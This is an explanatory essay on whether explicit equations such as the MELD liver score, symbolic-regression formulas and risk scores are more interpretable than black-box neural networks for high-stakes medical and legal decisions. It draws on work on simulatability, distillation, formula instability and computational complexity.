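# Are explicit equations more interpretable than black-box networks for high-stakes decisions?

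## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Many researchers hold that an equation is safer than a neural network for serious decisions because people can read an equation and catch its mistakes. Sceptics doubt that readability makes models that much safer, and worry about giving up accuracy to get it. The debate spans medicine, criminal justice and defence. Liver medicine is a convenient place to start because researchers have built both kinds of model to estimate a patient's risk of dying in the coming months.

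### One risk, two models

The equation is the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD. It dates from 2000, and in 2002 the United Network for Organ Sharing adopted it to rank patients on the US waiting list for donor livers. Katayama, Abuelkasem and Wang (2026), in *Comparison of Postoperative MELD‐Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation*, give the original version:

MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

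Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, bilirubin is a pigment that builds up when the liver fails, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm. Any lab value below 1 counts as 1, and creatinine above 4.0 counts as 4.0.

For a patient with creatinine of 2.0, bilirubin of 3.0 and an INR of 1.5, the three terms come to 6.6, 4.2 and 4.5, and the constant brings the total to about 22. Of the candidates who joined the US list between 1999 and 2001 with a score in the twenties, roughly one in five died within three months. A doctor can reproduce the score with a pocket calculator and see how much each term contributes. Creatinine contributes the most points for this patient. If it doubled to 4.0, the score would rise by another 6.6, but a second doubling would add nothing because the formula caps creatinine at 4.0.

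The example network comes from *Predicting mortality among patients with liver cirrhosis in electronic health records* (Guo, Mazumder and colleagues, 2021), which used the records of 34,575 patients with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver). The network takes 41 inputs, including age, laboratory results and details of the last hospital stay, and has four hidden layers of 128 nodes. Each node multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. A final node converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If each input is a single number, the network has about 55,000 weights and constants.

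The doctor gets only the final number, say 0.21, and a printout of all the weights would add nothing usable. Guo and colleagues ran a separate method on the trained network to rank its inputs by importance, and the MELD inputs came out near the top, along with haemoglobin and some liver enzymes. That ranking gives a general idea of which inputs matter, but it does not let anyone retrace how the network calculated 0.21 for a particular patient.

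The network ranked patients by their risk of death within 90 days better than MELD did, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.81. (AUC measures how well a model ranks cases by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.) The network also used far more inputs than MELD, so the gap is not due simply to MELD being an equation. However, a logistic regression, which is also an equation, reached only 0.80 with the same 41 inputs as the network.

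Both models are illustrations here, and practice has moved on from each. *Introducing the TOP framework* reports that, since July 2023, liver allocation has used a MELD variant that adds sex, sodium and albumin. *Forecasting Waitlist Trajectories for Patients With Metabolic Dysfunction–Associated Steatohepatitis Cirrhosis* describes a deep-learning model, built on 17,551 patients, that forecasts both death and transplant on the waiting list.

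An **equation-form model** is a predictive model whose whole calculation is an explicit formula over named inputs. A **black-box network** is a neural network whose calculation is too large for a person to follow, even when all its weights are known. A **high-stakes decision** is one that can seriously affect someone's health, liberty, livelihood or life. A **post-hoc explanation** is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training, like the ranking of inputs above. SHAP and LIME, two widely used post-hoc methods, estimate how much each input contributed to a particular output.

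Not every neural network is a black box. The one in *Artificial neural network-based models used for predicting 28- and 90-day mortality* has eight inputs and two hidden nodes, so it has about 21 weights and constants, and someone could write it out on a few lines of paper. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Liver Transplantation* describes GEMA-AI, another liver model, as an interpretable neural network; it has four inputs. The important distinction is whether a person can follow the calculation, which can be true of both small equations and small networks.

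### Too complex, or kept secret

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model can be a black box either because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner refuses to disclose it. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Experts designed it by hand, and it draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin concludes from its documentation that COMPAS would probably count as an interpretable model if the company published it.

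Secrecy and complexity also need different remedies. Publishing a model removes the secrecy but not the complexity, since the liver network would be just as hard to follow with every weight in print. Outsiders at least know the inputs and structure of a complex public model and can study it piece by piece, whereas they may not even be able to run test cases on a secret one. Rudin adds that a very short secret formula is easy to reverse-engineer, which gives a vendor a reason to make it longer than it needs to be.

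If people scrutinise a published equation better than a proprietary network, the cause could be that the equation was published, and have little to do with its being an equation. A fair test would therefore compare an equation and a network that are either both published or both secret.

### What advocates claim

Rudin's 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* is the usual reference for the case against black boxes. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of training opaque models and then adding explanations. Such an explanation, she argues, is a second model that imitates the first and so must differ from it somewhere. She also denies that interpretability usually reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful variables. She suggests a rule that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an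 interpretable model performed equally well. By "interpretable" she means a model "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain, for example that a certain risk can only rise with age. Besides equations, this includes point scores, short lists of if-then rules, small decision trees and models that add up one curve per input. We call the whole class **interpretable-by-design models**. Rudin also grants that no single definition of interpretability will suit every field.

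So her argument doesn't cover every formula. Some recent work on equations is less cautious. In *DeepPySR*, Chen, Vinsen and colleagues (2026) present a program for **symbolic regression**, which searches for a short mathematical expression that fits the data. They write of the resulting formulas, "This transparency is crucial in clinical medicine and social science". *Turning Time Series into Algebraic Equations* (2026) calls a linear model "fully interpretable", on the grounds that each coefficient captures the contribution of its input. Whether that is right depends on what "interpretable" means.

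### Three meanings of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complains that researchers call models interpretable without defining the term, and splits the idea of a transparent model into three. A small linear formula, with invented numbers, is enough to show them:

flu risk score = 1 + 2 × (over 65) + 3 × (weak immune system) − 1 × (vaccinated)

Each bracket counts as 1 if the description fits the person and 0 if it doesn't.

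**Simulatability** is how well a person can work out what the model will output for a given case. A vaccinated 70-year-old with a healthy immune system scores 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, which takes a few seconds to calculate. Lipton's strict version requires that a person be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. A linear formula with 300 terms would fail that test. He also distinguishes the size of the whole model from the amount of calculation needed for one prediction. A decision tree may have a thousand branches, but any one patient follows a single short path through it, so each prediction is easy to check even though the whole tree is hard to take in.

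**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and step of the model has a meaning of its own. In the flu formula, old age adds 2 and vaccination subtracts 1. If a statistician's composite of forty laboratory values replaced "weak immune system", the arithmetic would be just as easy, but the reader would no longer know what the 3 refers to. Lipton warns against reading too much into the weights even in the original formula, because the sign of the vaccination weight can depend on whether the formula also includes old age and immune deficiency.

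MELD 3.0, the 2021 version of the liver score, shows how decomposability can decrease gradually. One of its terms multiplies sodium by the logarithm of bilirubin. With the coefficients that Katayama and colleagues list, the weight on log bilirubin is 4.56 when sodium is 137 and only 1.68 when sodium is 125. The formula is fully visible and can be worked out by hand, but bilirubin no longer has a single weight that applies to every patient.

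**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure, not the finished model. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on previously unseen data. Lipton notes that deep learning offers no such guarantee, and equations don't automatically come with one either. Schnur observes in *Learning Symbolic Models for Interpretability in Healthcare Applications* that the common methods of symbolic regression rely heavily on random choices during the search, so a formula can be easy to simulate even though the process that produced it is hard to predict.

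Lipton argues that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense, and partly for this reason he disputes the blanket preference for linear models over deep networks. For high-stakes decisions, simulatability and decomposability seem to matter most, because a judge or doctor deciding a single case has little use for a proof that the model's training converges.

### From a written formula to a better decision

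None of these notions mentions a decision. To get from "this model is an equation" to "patients or defendants are better off", five things have to happen:

1. Someone writes the model down as a formula.
2. The person who has to decide reads it.
3. That person understands it.
4. That person notices when its output is wrong, which is **error detection**.
5. The decision improves as a result.

Each step can fail while the ones before it hold.

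Schnur argues that symbolic models are highly accessible in the clinic because they use mathematics that people typically learn by the end of high school. This is a conjecture, since her experiments used synthetic data and tested no readers. *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (Aldeia, Romano and colleagues, 2025) also advocates symbolic regression, but concedes that purely mathematical expressions demand a mathematical literacy that makes them less attractive than decision trees. Even doctors who can read a formula may not look at it. Eurotransplant, a European organ-allocation body, has used a four-input score since March 2025. Its *reMELD-Na calculator* page computes the score but refers readers to a manual for the formula. A doctor who uses only the calculator enters four values and receives a number, which is close to what a black-box network offers.

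Some formulas are hard to understand even for a reader willing to work through them. Chen and colleagues label their equation for body fat interpretable, but one of its parts is the sine of 738.74 times the neck measurement plus a further sine of body weight. The dataset records necks in centimetres, so a difference of less than a tenth of a millimetre takes that sine through a full cycle. Over that cycle, the predicted body fat of someone who weighs 180 pounds varies by about three percentage points. Tape measures are not that precise, so in practice this part of the formula adds noise, and a reader would need some trigonometry and a calculator to find that out.

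A person can read a formula without understanding it. *Developing a novel Comorbidities Index for predicting 10-year mortality in Prostate Cancer* (2026) reports a formula that uses only addition, subtraction and division. One part divides a count of heart and psychiatric treatments by the sum of two ratios, tumour grade to smoking burden and previous kidney removal to solvent exposure. Every symbol is legible, but it is hard to say what the ratio of tumour grade to smoking would mean to a urologist, or how the urologist would recognise a wrong one.

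MELD shows that an error can persist for years in an equation that doctors understand. The original equation has only three terms, but it underestimated how ill women were because it relies on creatinine, which tends to be lower in women than in men with the same degree of kidney disease. The equation was public from 2000, but the version designed to correct the problem came in 2021 and entered liver allocation in 2023. Readers could not find the fault from the formula alone. They needed to know about this difference in creatinine or see how patients fared. Defenders of equations can fairly reply that the open formula made the fault easier to diagnose and to repair with an added term.

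The last step depends on what people do with a model once they understand it. **Reliance** is how far a person's decision follows the model's output, whether that output is right or wrong. A doctor may spot a bad score but have no authority to depart from it, or may overrule a good score for a poor reason. People may also trust a sensible-looking formula more than they should, in which case reading it would increase their reliance on wrong outputs as well as right ones.

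## How equations are learned from data

In ordinary regression, a statistician chooses the shape of the equation, such as a weighted sum, and the computer uses the data only to set the weights. Symbolic regression uses the data to find the shape as well. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, traces it to the genetic programming of the early 1990s, which created computer programs by imitating natural selection. Many symbolic regression methods still work this way.

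The computer stores each candidate formula as an **expression tree**. Variables and constants are at the tips of the branches, and operations such as + and × are where branches meet. The computer calculates a result by working inwards from the tips. For example, the formula D + 10 is a + with two branches, D and 10. A formula's **expression size** is the number of variables, constants and operations in it, so D + 10 has size 3.

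### A search worked by hand

Doctors usually estimate mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries, as one third of the systolic (upper) blood pressure reading plus two thirds of the diastolic (lower) one. A program without that rule would have to find it from examples, such as these four invented patients:

| Systolic (S) | Diastolic (D) | Mean pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 75 | 90 |
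| 150 | 90 | 110 |
| 90 | 60 | 70 |
| 180 | 90 | 120 |

The program starts with random formulas, such as D + 10 and 0.5 × (S − D). It scores each one by its mean squared error, the average of the squared prediction errors. D + 10 is off by 5, 10, 0 and 20, so its mean squared error is (25 + 100 + 0 + 400) / 4, or about 131. The other formula is much worse, at about 4,900.

The program then varies the formulas. **Mutation** makes a random change to one formula, such as turning + into ×. **Crossover** swaps branches between two formulas. If the 10 in the first formula changes places with the whole of the second, one child is D + 0.5 × (S − D), with an error of 102, and the other is the number 10. Aldeia notes that researchers have argued for decades about whether crossover helps, because swapping random branches can easily produce a formula worse than both parents.

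The first child has the right shape, but its constant, 0.5, is wrong. A standard optimisation routine now adjusts the constant until the error stops falling. Here the error reaches zero at one third. Early programs lacked this step and drew their constants at random, so they could find an equation with the right shape and still discard it because its constant was wrong.

The program keeps the better formulas and repeats the cycle, often for a hundred generations or more. The simplest versions, like the one in *Using interpretable machine learning to predict bloodstream infection and antimicrobial resistance*, keep whichever formulas predict best. Many current programs weigh size as well. They drop a formula if another is at least as good on both error and size and better on one of them. What survives is a list on which every extra bit of size buys some accuracy:

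| Size | Formula | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5 | 369 |
| 3 | 1.24 × D | 25 |
| 5 | 0.455 × (S + D) | 3.4 |
| 7 | D + ⅓ × (S − D) | 0 |

The next step is to choose one of these formulas. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes the rule in PySR, a widely used program, which is to take the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added size. Here that is the last formula, because its error falls to zero. With real measurements, no formula reaches zero error, and the choice is less clear.

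Picking the formula of size 5 would be a mistake, though an understandable one, because it comes within 3 points of the correct value for all four patients. For someone with readings of 200 and 60, it gives 118 instead of 107. No one could detect this problem from the four examples, because in each of them the upper reading was between 1.5 and 2 times the lower one.

### A formula for resistant hypertension

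In *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models* (2023), La Cava, Lee and colleagues tried this kind of search on real patient records. They wanted to find people doctors should screen for primary aldosteronism, an adrenal disorder that raises blood pressure and often goes undiagnosed, though it is very treatable. One warning sign is treatment-resistant hypertension, which is blood pressure that stays high on three drugs or takes four to control.

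The study covered 1,200 primary-care patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. A study physician reviewed the charts and recorded who had the condition, and the researchers extracted 331 variables from the electronic records. After excluding one patient, they used 899 for training and 300 for the final test.

Their program, FEAT (the feature engineering automation tool), combines two methods. An evolutionary search builds features such as "calcium above 10.1", and logistic regression gives each feature a weight. To keep the results readable, the researchers allowed the search only comparisons and the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. The formula for resistant hypertension came out with six terms:

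| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| More than one visit while on three or more blood pressure drugs | +1.33 |
| Average systolic pressure above 128.6 | +0.95 |
| Variability in the yearly number of visits while on two drugs | −0.52 |
| Median of 1.25 or more visits a year while on four or more drugs | +0.49 |
| More than 40 mentions of hypertension in the notes | +0.42 |
| Highest calcium result above 10.1 mg/dL | +0.40 |

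The model adds up the weighted terms, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and flags anyone above 0.40.

On the test patients, the formula had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a random forest, a black-box model that averages many decision trees. The forest had a larger lead, 0.90 to 0.78, on the area under the precision-recall curve, which puts more weight on whether flagged patients have the condition. By the researchers' count, the formula had a size of 11 and the forest 119,760. In a random sample of 200 test patients, the formula flagged 62% of the resistant cases, and an estimated 70% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

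La Cava and colleagues think the loss of accuracy is worth it because a clinician can second-guess a formula this short. That is plausible, but they judged readability from the model's size and plots of its behaviour, and didn't test whether clinicians would catch its errors. Some of those errors occurred because the formula was so short. It wrongly flagged some patients with heart failure or kidney disease, whom the study's definition excluded, while a larger regression model lowered those patients' scores using creatinine and diagnosis codes.

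One of the six terms in a model for predicting resistant hypertension was calcium, which surprised the researchers because no clinical standard for the condition mentions it. In the records, high calcium went with longer prescriptions of thiazide diuretics, blood pressure drugs that can disturb calcium levels. *Interpreting a glass-box clinical prediction model of resistant hypertension* (Cava Lab, 2023) explains that the term probably identifies some patients who actually take their tablets, which a prescription record can't show. The unexpected term was easy to spot because the model was so short, but working out what it meant took a separate analysis of the data.

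### Formulas with cut-offs

Five of those six terms have a cut-off, as do many rules in medicine. Standard symbolic regression handles cut-offs poorly because it builds formulas mostly from smooth operations, and its routines for fitting constants need the error to change gradually as a constant changes.

Aldeia and colleagues' program, Brush, adds an if-then-else operation to the search. For each condition, it looks for the cut-off that splits the patients into two groups with the least variation in outcomes within each group. It then fits the remaining constants, using only the patients who reach a given branch to fit the constants in that branch.

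One test of Brush used records from 10,000 emergency patients, with 77 variables. The task was to relearn two existing triage scores, CART and a simplified MEWS, which hospitals use to spot patients about to deteriorate. This is easier than predicting what happened to the patients, because an exact rule exists for the program to find. On the same precision-recall measure as above, Brush scored 0.99 on CART with if-then-else operations and 0.78 without them. Ordinary decision trees did slightly better than Brush on these tasks.

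One of the printed formulas for CART has 62 nodes. Its first condition classifies anyone with a breathing rate of 21 or more as high risk, which is cruder than the original score, where a rate of 21 to 23 adds only 8 of the 12 points needed for high risk. The last branch, which applies to patients who meet none of the earlier conditions, divides −189.94 by the patient's oxygen saturation. CART doesn't use oxygen saturation at all, and Aldeia and colleagues say that the term may be an artefact. The term is −1.94 at a saturation of 98% and −2.37 at 80%, so it wrongly gives a slightly lower risk to a patient who is short of oxygen. Being able to find this fault by reading the formula is a real advantage over a network, but the reader has to reach the last branch and check the sign.

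Logistic-gated operators take a different approach to cut-offs. Deng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Auditable Unit‑Aware Thresholds in Symbolic Regression via Logistic‑Gated Operators*, replace the abrupt switch with a steep but smooth one:

gate(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

Here b is the cut-off and a sets how sharp the switch is. With b = 70 and a = 1, a blood pressure of 65 gives 0.007, 70 gives 0.5 and 75 gives 0.993. The program learns both numbers and converts b back into ordinary units so a doctor can compare it with a guideline.

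The researchers compared 13 cut-points from two intensive-care databases and a US health survey with guideline values. Four were within 10% of the guideline value, and three more were within 20%. The cut-point for fasting glucose was 99.0 mg/dL, compared with 100 in the guideline, and the one for mean arterial pressure was 69.9, compared with 65. For lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, the cut-point in one database was 4.72, compared with a guideline value of 2.0.

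Percentage difference is a crude test of clinical agreement. Oxygen saturation counts among the seven because 76% is within 20% of the guideline's 92%, but a patient at 76% is already in serious danger. Deng and colleagues interpret the cut-points far from the guideline values as alarms for extreme risk or as early warnings. That may be right, but they arrived at this interpretation after seeing the results. The cut-points also don't show where patients start to die more often, because the target was a set of composite risk scores calculated from the same measurements.

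### Points, curves and networks

A **risk score** is a formula that estimates risk by adding a few whole-number points. *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models* (2019) describes using one as "adding and subtracting a few numbers". A common way to make a risk score is to fit a regression and round the weights, but rounding can cause large errors. For example, three weights of 0.4 all round to zero, so the total for a patient with all three risk factors is 1.2 too low. According to *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), rounding and rescaling can distort the predicted risks in ways that are difficult to fix.

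RiskSLIM, a method by Ustun and Rudin, avoids rounding by searching only over whole-number weights. It has to find the combination with the lowest prediction error while keeping the number of inputs small, which is a hard search. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) reports that SLIM, a related method that classifies people instead of estimating their risk, ran in under ten minutes on 1,922 cases. Deng and colleagues object that RiskSLIM needs proprietary software and works with only a handful of inputs.

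A **generalized additive model (GAM)** replaces the points with curves:

log-odds of the outcome = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(creatinine) + …

Each f is a curve learned from the data, and anyone can plot it to see, for example, how risk changes with age. Whether a GAM is an equation-form model is debatable, because the sum is explicit but a computer may store each curve as a long table of values with no short formula. Cut-offs appear only as bends or steps in the curve. The added flexibility can improve accuracy. On one of Deng and colleagues' intensive-care tasks, a type of GAM reached an AUC of 0.998, while their gated formulas averaged 0.84.

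Kolmogorov-Arnold networks extend the same idea. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies a number by a weight. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, each connection applies a learned curve, and each node adds up what arrives:

y = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ)

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) with one layer and one output is a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one learned curve per input. Further layers pass the sums through more curves, so the inputs can interact. Liu and colleagues introduced these networks in *KAN* (2024), along with software that turns a trained network into a formula. The software stretches and shifts functions from a library, such as x², log x and sin x, to fit each learned curve, then replaces the curve with the best match.

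Panczyk, Erdem and Radaideh (2025), in *Opening the Black-Box*, trained Kolmogorov-Arnold networks on eight datasets from nuclear engineering. The networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones when the number of outputs was limited, and they produced equations for all eight datasets. The researchers call these models "perfectly interpretable", which is too generous because the equations varied in length. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) points out that an accurate network may contain curves that no simple function matches, so a good fit doesn't guarantee a simple formula.

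### Fitting an equation to an existing network

Researchers can also derive an equation from a trained network, a method called **distillation**. They feed the network many inputs, record its outputs, and search for an equation that reproduces them. Distillation fits the equation to the network's predictions, whereas ordinary symbolic regression fits it to patients' actual outcomes.

Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, fit an equation to a black-box model and call the result "a model of a model". They use Meijer G-functions, which become familiar functions at particular parameter settings, rather than evolving a population of formulas. Adjusting the parameters changes one function continuously into another, so the computer can reduce the error in small steps. Many of the settings in between give no familiar function, so an equation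 that fits well may still be unreadable.

*SymTorch* is a newer tool that applies PySR to any part of a network. One of its experiments shows why distillation is only approximate. Tan and colleagues asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and fitted equations to its answers. The correct formula, x₀ + x₁, was among the final candidates, but the selection rule picked a longer one with sine and reciprocal terms. The researchers think the model mostly gets the sums right but makes small systematic errors. If so, the longer formula describes the model's actual behavior more closely than the correct one does.

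Large networks pose a further problem because the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the number of inputs. When Tan and colleagues replaced one layer of another language model with equations, they first had to compress its inputs to 32 numbers. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 0.444. In most of their tests, compression alone worsened the model's predictions nearly as much as compression and equations together.

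Equations distilled from a network sometimes predict better than the network itself, as they did on average over 200 new trajectories in a simulation of chaotic motion. That is a good reason to use the equations instead, but it also makes them a poor guide to the network's mistakes.

A hospital would need to be clear about whether the equation or the network makes its predictions. If the equation replaces the network, doctors can read the model that makes the predictions and judge it by its own accuracy. If the network still makes the predictions and the equation only explains them, a doctor may check the equation, find it reasonable, and act on a prediction that the equation would not have made. This is Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes, and it applies even when the explanation is a simple formula.

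### Different runs, different formulas

Most of these methods involve random choices, so a second run on the same data can produce a different formula. For example, if a Kolmogorov-Arnold network is trained only on data between x = 0 and x = 0.5, either x² or 2 − 2 cos x can fit, because the two curves differ by at most about 0.005 in that range. Chance differences in training then determine which function ends up in the formula. But at x = 6, the first function gives 36 and the second gives 0.08.

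Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tested this on ten known physics formulas. They changed one setting at a time: the random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices), the network's width, the strength of the penalty that keeps it simple, or the number of pruning rounds. The standard method, which matches each curve to a function separately, often returned different formulas after minor changes. Its accuracy also varied widely. On one task, its mean squared error averaged 1,310 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210.

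Sovrano and colleagues' remedy is to try each candidate function inside the whole network, retrain briefly, and keep the function that gives the lowest overall error. On the formula for friction, which only multiplies two numbers, the median error fell from 9.49 to 0.02, but that result also relied on a different way of representing the curves. With the new representation, matching curves separately still had the lowest median error on three of the ten formulas. In general, they found that testing functions in context gave more consistent formulas, though not always the same one.

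The clinical formulas vary as well. In one of Deng and colleagues' intensive-care databases, the middle half of the recovered creatinine cut-points ran from 1.54 to 4.86 mg/dL, roughly the span from mild kidney trouble to severe kidney failure. For mean arterial pressure, the same range was only 69.1 to 70.0, so some parts of a formula can be much more stable than others. Because FEAT is sensitive to the random seed, La Cava and colleagues ran it ten times, discarded the weakest quarter of the models and kept the smallest of the rest, a procedure they call ad hoc.

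A published formula gives the same answer for the same patient every time, but fitting it again may produce a different formula. Networks also change when someone retrains them with a new random seed. This instability matters more for equations because people read them, and may take a term like calcium for a fact about the disease when another run would have left it out. A hospital that refits its model to a new year of records may also get a formula with different terms, and doctors who had learned to check the old one would have to learn to check the new one.

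## When a person can read and analyse a formula

The case for using a formula rests on what people can do with it, regardless of how a program found it. The original MELD equation, which scores liver patients from their creatinine, bilirubin and INR, is a good example because it has only three terms.

### What a short formula permits

A doctor can calculate a patient's MELD score by hand and work out how it would change if one result changed. MELD adds up its terms, so doubling bilirubin from any value of 1 or more adds 3.78 × ln 2, or about 2.6 points, whatever the other two results are.

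Anyone can also work out the formula's limits. Lab values below 1 count as 1, and ln 1 is zero, so no patient can score less than 6.43. If a hospital's software shows a MELD score of 3, the software has a fault. Creatinine is capped at 4.0, so it can add at most 9.57 × ln 4, or 13.3 points.

A reader can also prove that a worse result, meaning a higher creatinine, bilirubin or INR, never lowers the score, because all three weights are positive and a logarithm always rises with its input. This proof holds for every possible patient, whereas a test covers only the patients included in it. A network can have the same guarantee if its designers forbid negative weights, but ordinary networks have no such restriction. Deng and colleagues mention a similar option for symbolic regression, which is to build formal requirements into the search.

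MELD 3.0 takes more work to check. Its weight on log bilirubin varies with sodium but stays positive between 125 and 137, the lowest and highest sodium values the formula uses, so the score still can't fall as bilirubin rises. Low sodium is a bad sign in liver disease, so the score should also rise as sodium falls, but it doesn't always. The terms that contain sodium come to (137 − sodium) × (0.82 − 0.24 × ln(bilirubin)), and the second bracket becomes negative once bilirubin passes about 30. If a patient's bilirubin is 40, a drop in sodium from 137 to 125 lowers the score by 0.8 points. The reversal is small and affects only severely jaundiced patients, but a reader can find it with a few lines of algebra and no patient data.

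People can edit a short formula and know what will change. If a committee lowered MELD's creatinine cap from 4.0 to 3.0, patients with a creatinine of 3.0 or less would keep their scores, and no one else would lose more than 2.8 points. In a network, a first-layer weight affects a node that feeds every node in the next layer, so changing it could alter the predictions for a large and unknown group of patients.

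### The smallest change that flips a decision

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved theorems about which types of model are easier to analyse. They compared models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a single decision. The models they studied take only yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output.

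Suppose a clinic offers an antiviral drug to anyone who scores 4 or more on the invented flu formula:

flu risk score = 1 + 2 × (over 65) + 3 × (weak immune system) − 1 × (vaccinated)

An unvaccinated 70-year-old with a weak immune system scores 6 and gets the drug. To find the fewest answers that would have to change for the clinic to refuse, the computer ranks the answers by how many points each change would remove: 3 for the immune system, 2 for age and 1 for vaccination. It starts with the largest, and that change is enough because it lowers the score to 3. The immune system entry is the one worth double-checking, because a mistake about age or vaccination alone would leave the score at 4 or 5, which still qualifies for the drug.

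Taking the largest change first always works for a linear model, since each answer adds or subtracts the same amount whatever the others are. In a network with several layers, two changes that do nothing separately may flip the decision together, so the computer may have to try combinations. Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is **NP-complete** for these networks. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no method can find a solution quickly in every case unless a widely believed conjecture, P ≠ NP, is false. They proved this by showing that a fast method for networks would also quickly solve vertex cover, a graph problem already known to be NP-complete.

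They also asked how few answers are enough to settle the decision, and how many combinations of answers lead to a yes. For the 70-year-old, age and immune system are enough, because vaccination could only lower the score to 5. In the flu formula, three of the eight combinations lead to a yes.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that flip the decision | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
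| Fewest answers that settle it | Fast | NP-complete | Harder still |
| Number of combinations that get a yes | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

(#P-complete is the equivalent of NP-complete for counting problems.)

Exact counting is in general no easier for linear models than for networks, but a computer can quickly get a close approximation for a linear model and, on standard assumptions, can't for a network. Exact counting is also fast when a linear model's weights are small whole numbers, as in risk scores.

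These theorems are about the worst case, and a clinical network may be far from it. If the liver network of Guo and colleagues had 41 yes-or-no inputs, a computer could try all 11,521 ways to change up to three of them in about a second. The problem becomes serious with thousands of inputs, or when the smallest change involves many of them at once. Barceló and colleagues also don't claim to define interpretability definitively, since most definitions depend on people. They measure how much work a computer must do, and a hospital could leave that work to software for either kind of model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends the approach to ensembles, which combine many smaller models, and is also mostly theoretical.

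The fast results for linear models don't carry over to all formulas. Deciding whether any combination of true-or-false inputs makes a formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs true is NP-complete. La Cava and colleagues allowed those operations in their search for a hypertension formula. The formula they found was easy to analyse because it had six terms, but one with hundreds of such operations might not be.

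### A network is also a formula

As Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024) point out in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, a neural network with sigmoid units is technically a closed-form expression, meaning a finite combination of inputs, constants and standard functions. A sigmoid is the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A tiny network with two inputs, a and b, and two hidden nodes could look like this:

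h₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2a − b)))

h₂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + 3b)))

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−(4h₁ − 2h₂ + 1)))

Anyone can substitute the first two lines into the third and get a single equation in a and b. The same substitution works for the liver network, whose nodes use "the sum if positive, otherwise zero" in place of the sigmoid. Writing out that network with a name for each node would take 513 lines, most of them adding up 128 weighted terms. If it were written as a single equation, each of the 41 inputs would appear about 270 million times.

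So a model can't be safer just because it is an equation. Advocates of equations have short ones in mind, but symbolic regression doesn't reliably produce them. Aldeia lists needlessly complex formulas among the field's long-standing problems. Most programs deal with this by penalising expression size, on the assumption that smaller formulas are easier to understand.

### Which formulas people find hard

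Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tested that assumption with an online quiz. They generated 1,000 random formulas from up to four variables, simple constants, arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Each respondent answered eight multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

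Four questions were about simulatability. One example was to find the value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the denominator is very close to −1, so the answer is about −41. The other four were about decomposability, which the researchers tested by asking how a formula behaves as one variable moves through a range, for example whether its value stays within limits or is sometimes undefined.

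They collected 2,672 answers from 334 people. They then grouped formulas with the same features, dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, and gave each of the remaining 73 groups a score, which was the share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence. A linear model fitted to those scores gave:

readability = 79.1 − 0.2 × (size) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (nested non-arithmetic operations)

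Here, "size" means expression size. Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots, and one is nested if it acts directly on the result of another.

The formula 2a + 3b has a size of 7 and three operations, all arithmetic, so it scores 79.1 − 1.4 − 1.5 = 76.2. A search that penalises only size would instead choose sin(cos(a)), which has a size of 3 and two operations. But both of those operations are non-arithmetic and one is nested, so it scores 79.1 − 0.6 − 1.0 − 6.8 − 4.5 = 66.2. Applying a sine to a cosine lowers the score by 8.6 points, about as much as adding five more weighted inputs to a sum.

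When Virgolin and colleagues used their score in a search program in place of formula size, the resulting formulas were at least as accurate on 13 datasets. The score is therefore a reasonable replacement for a crude size penalty, but it is still a rough guide to what people understand. It accounts for only about half of the variation in the quiz results, and its mean error of 26% is large compared with the 10-point difference between the two formulas above. The researchers recruited through university departments, Twitter and a Reddit forum for casual mathematics, so their respondents were probably more comfortable with formulas than most doctors or judges.

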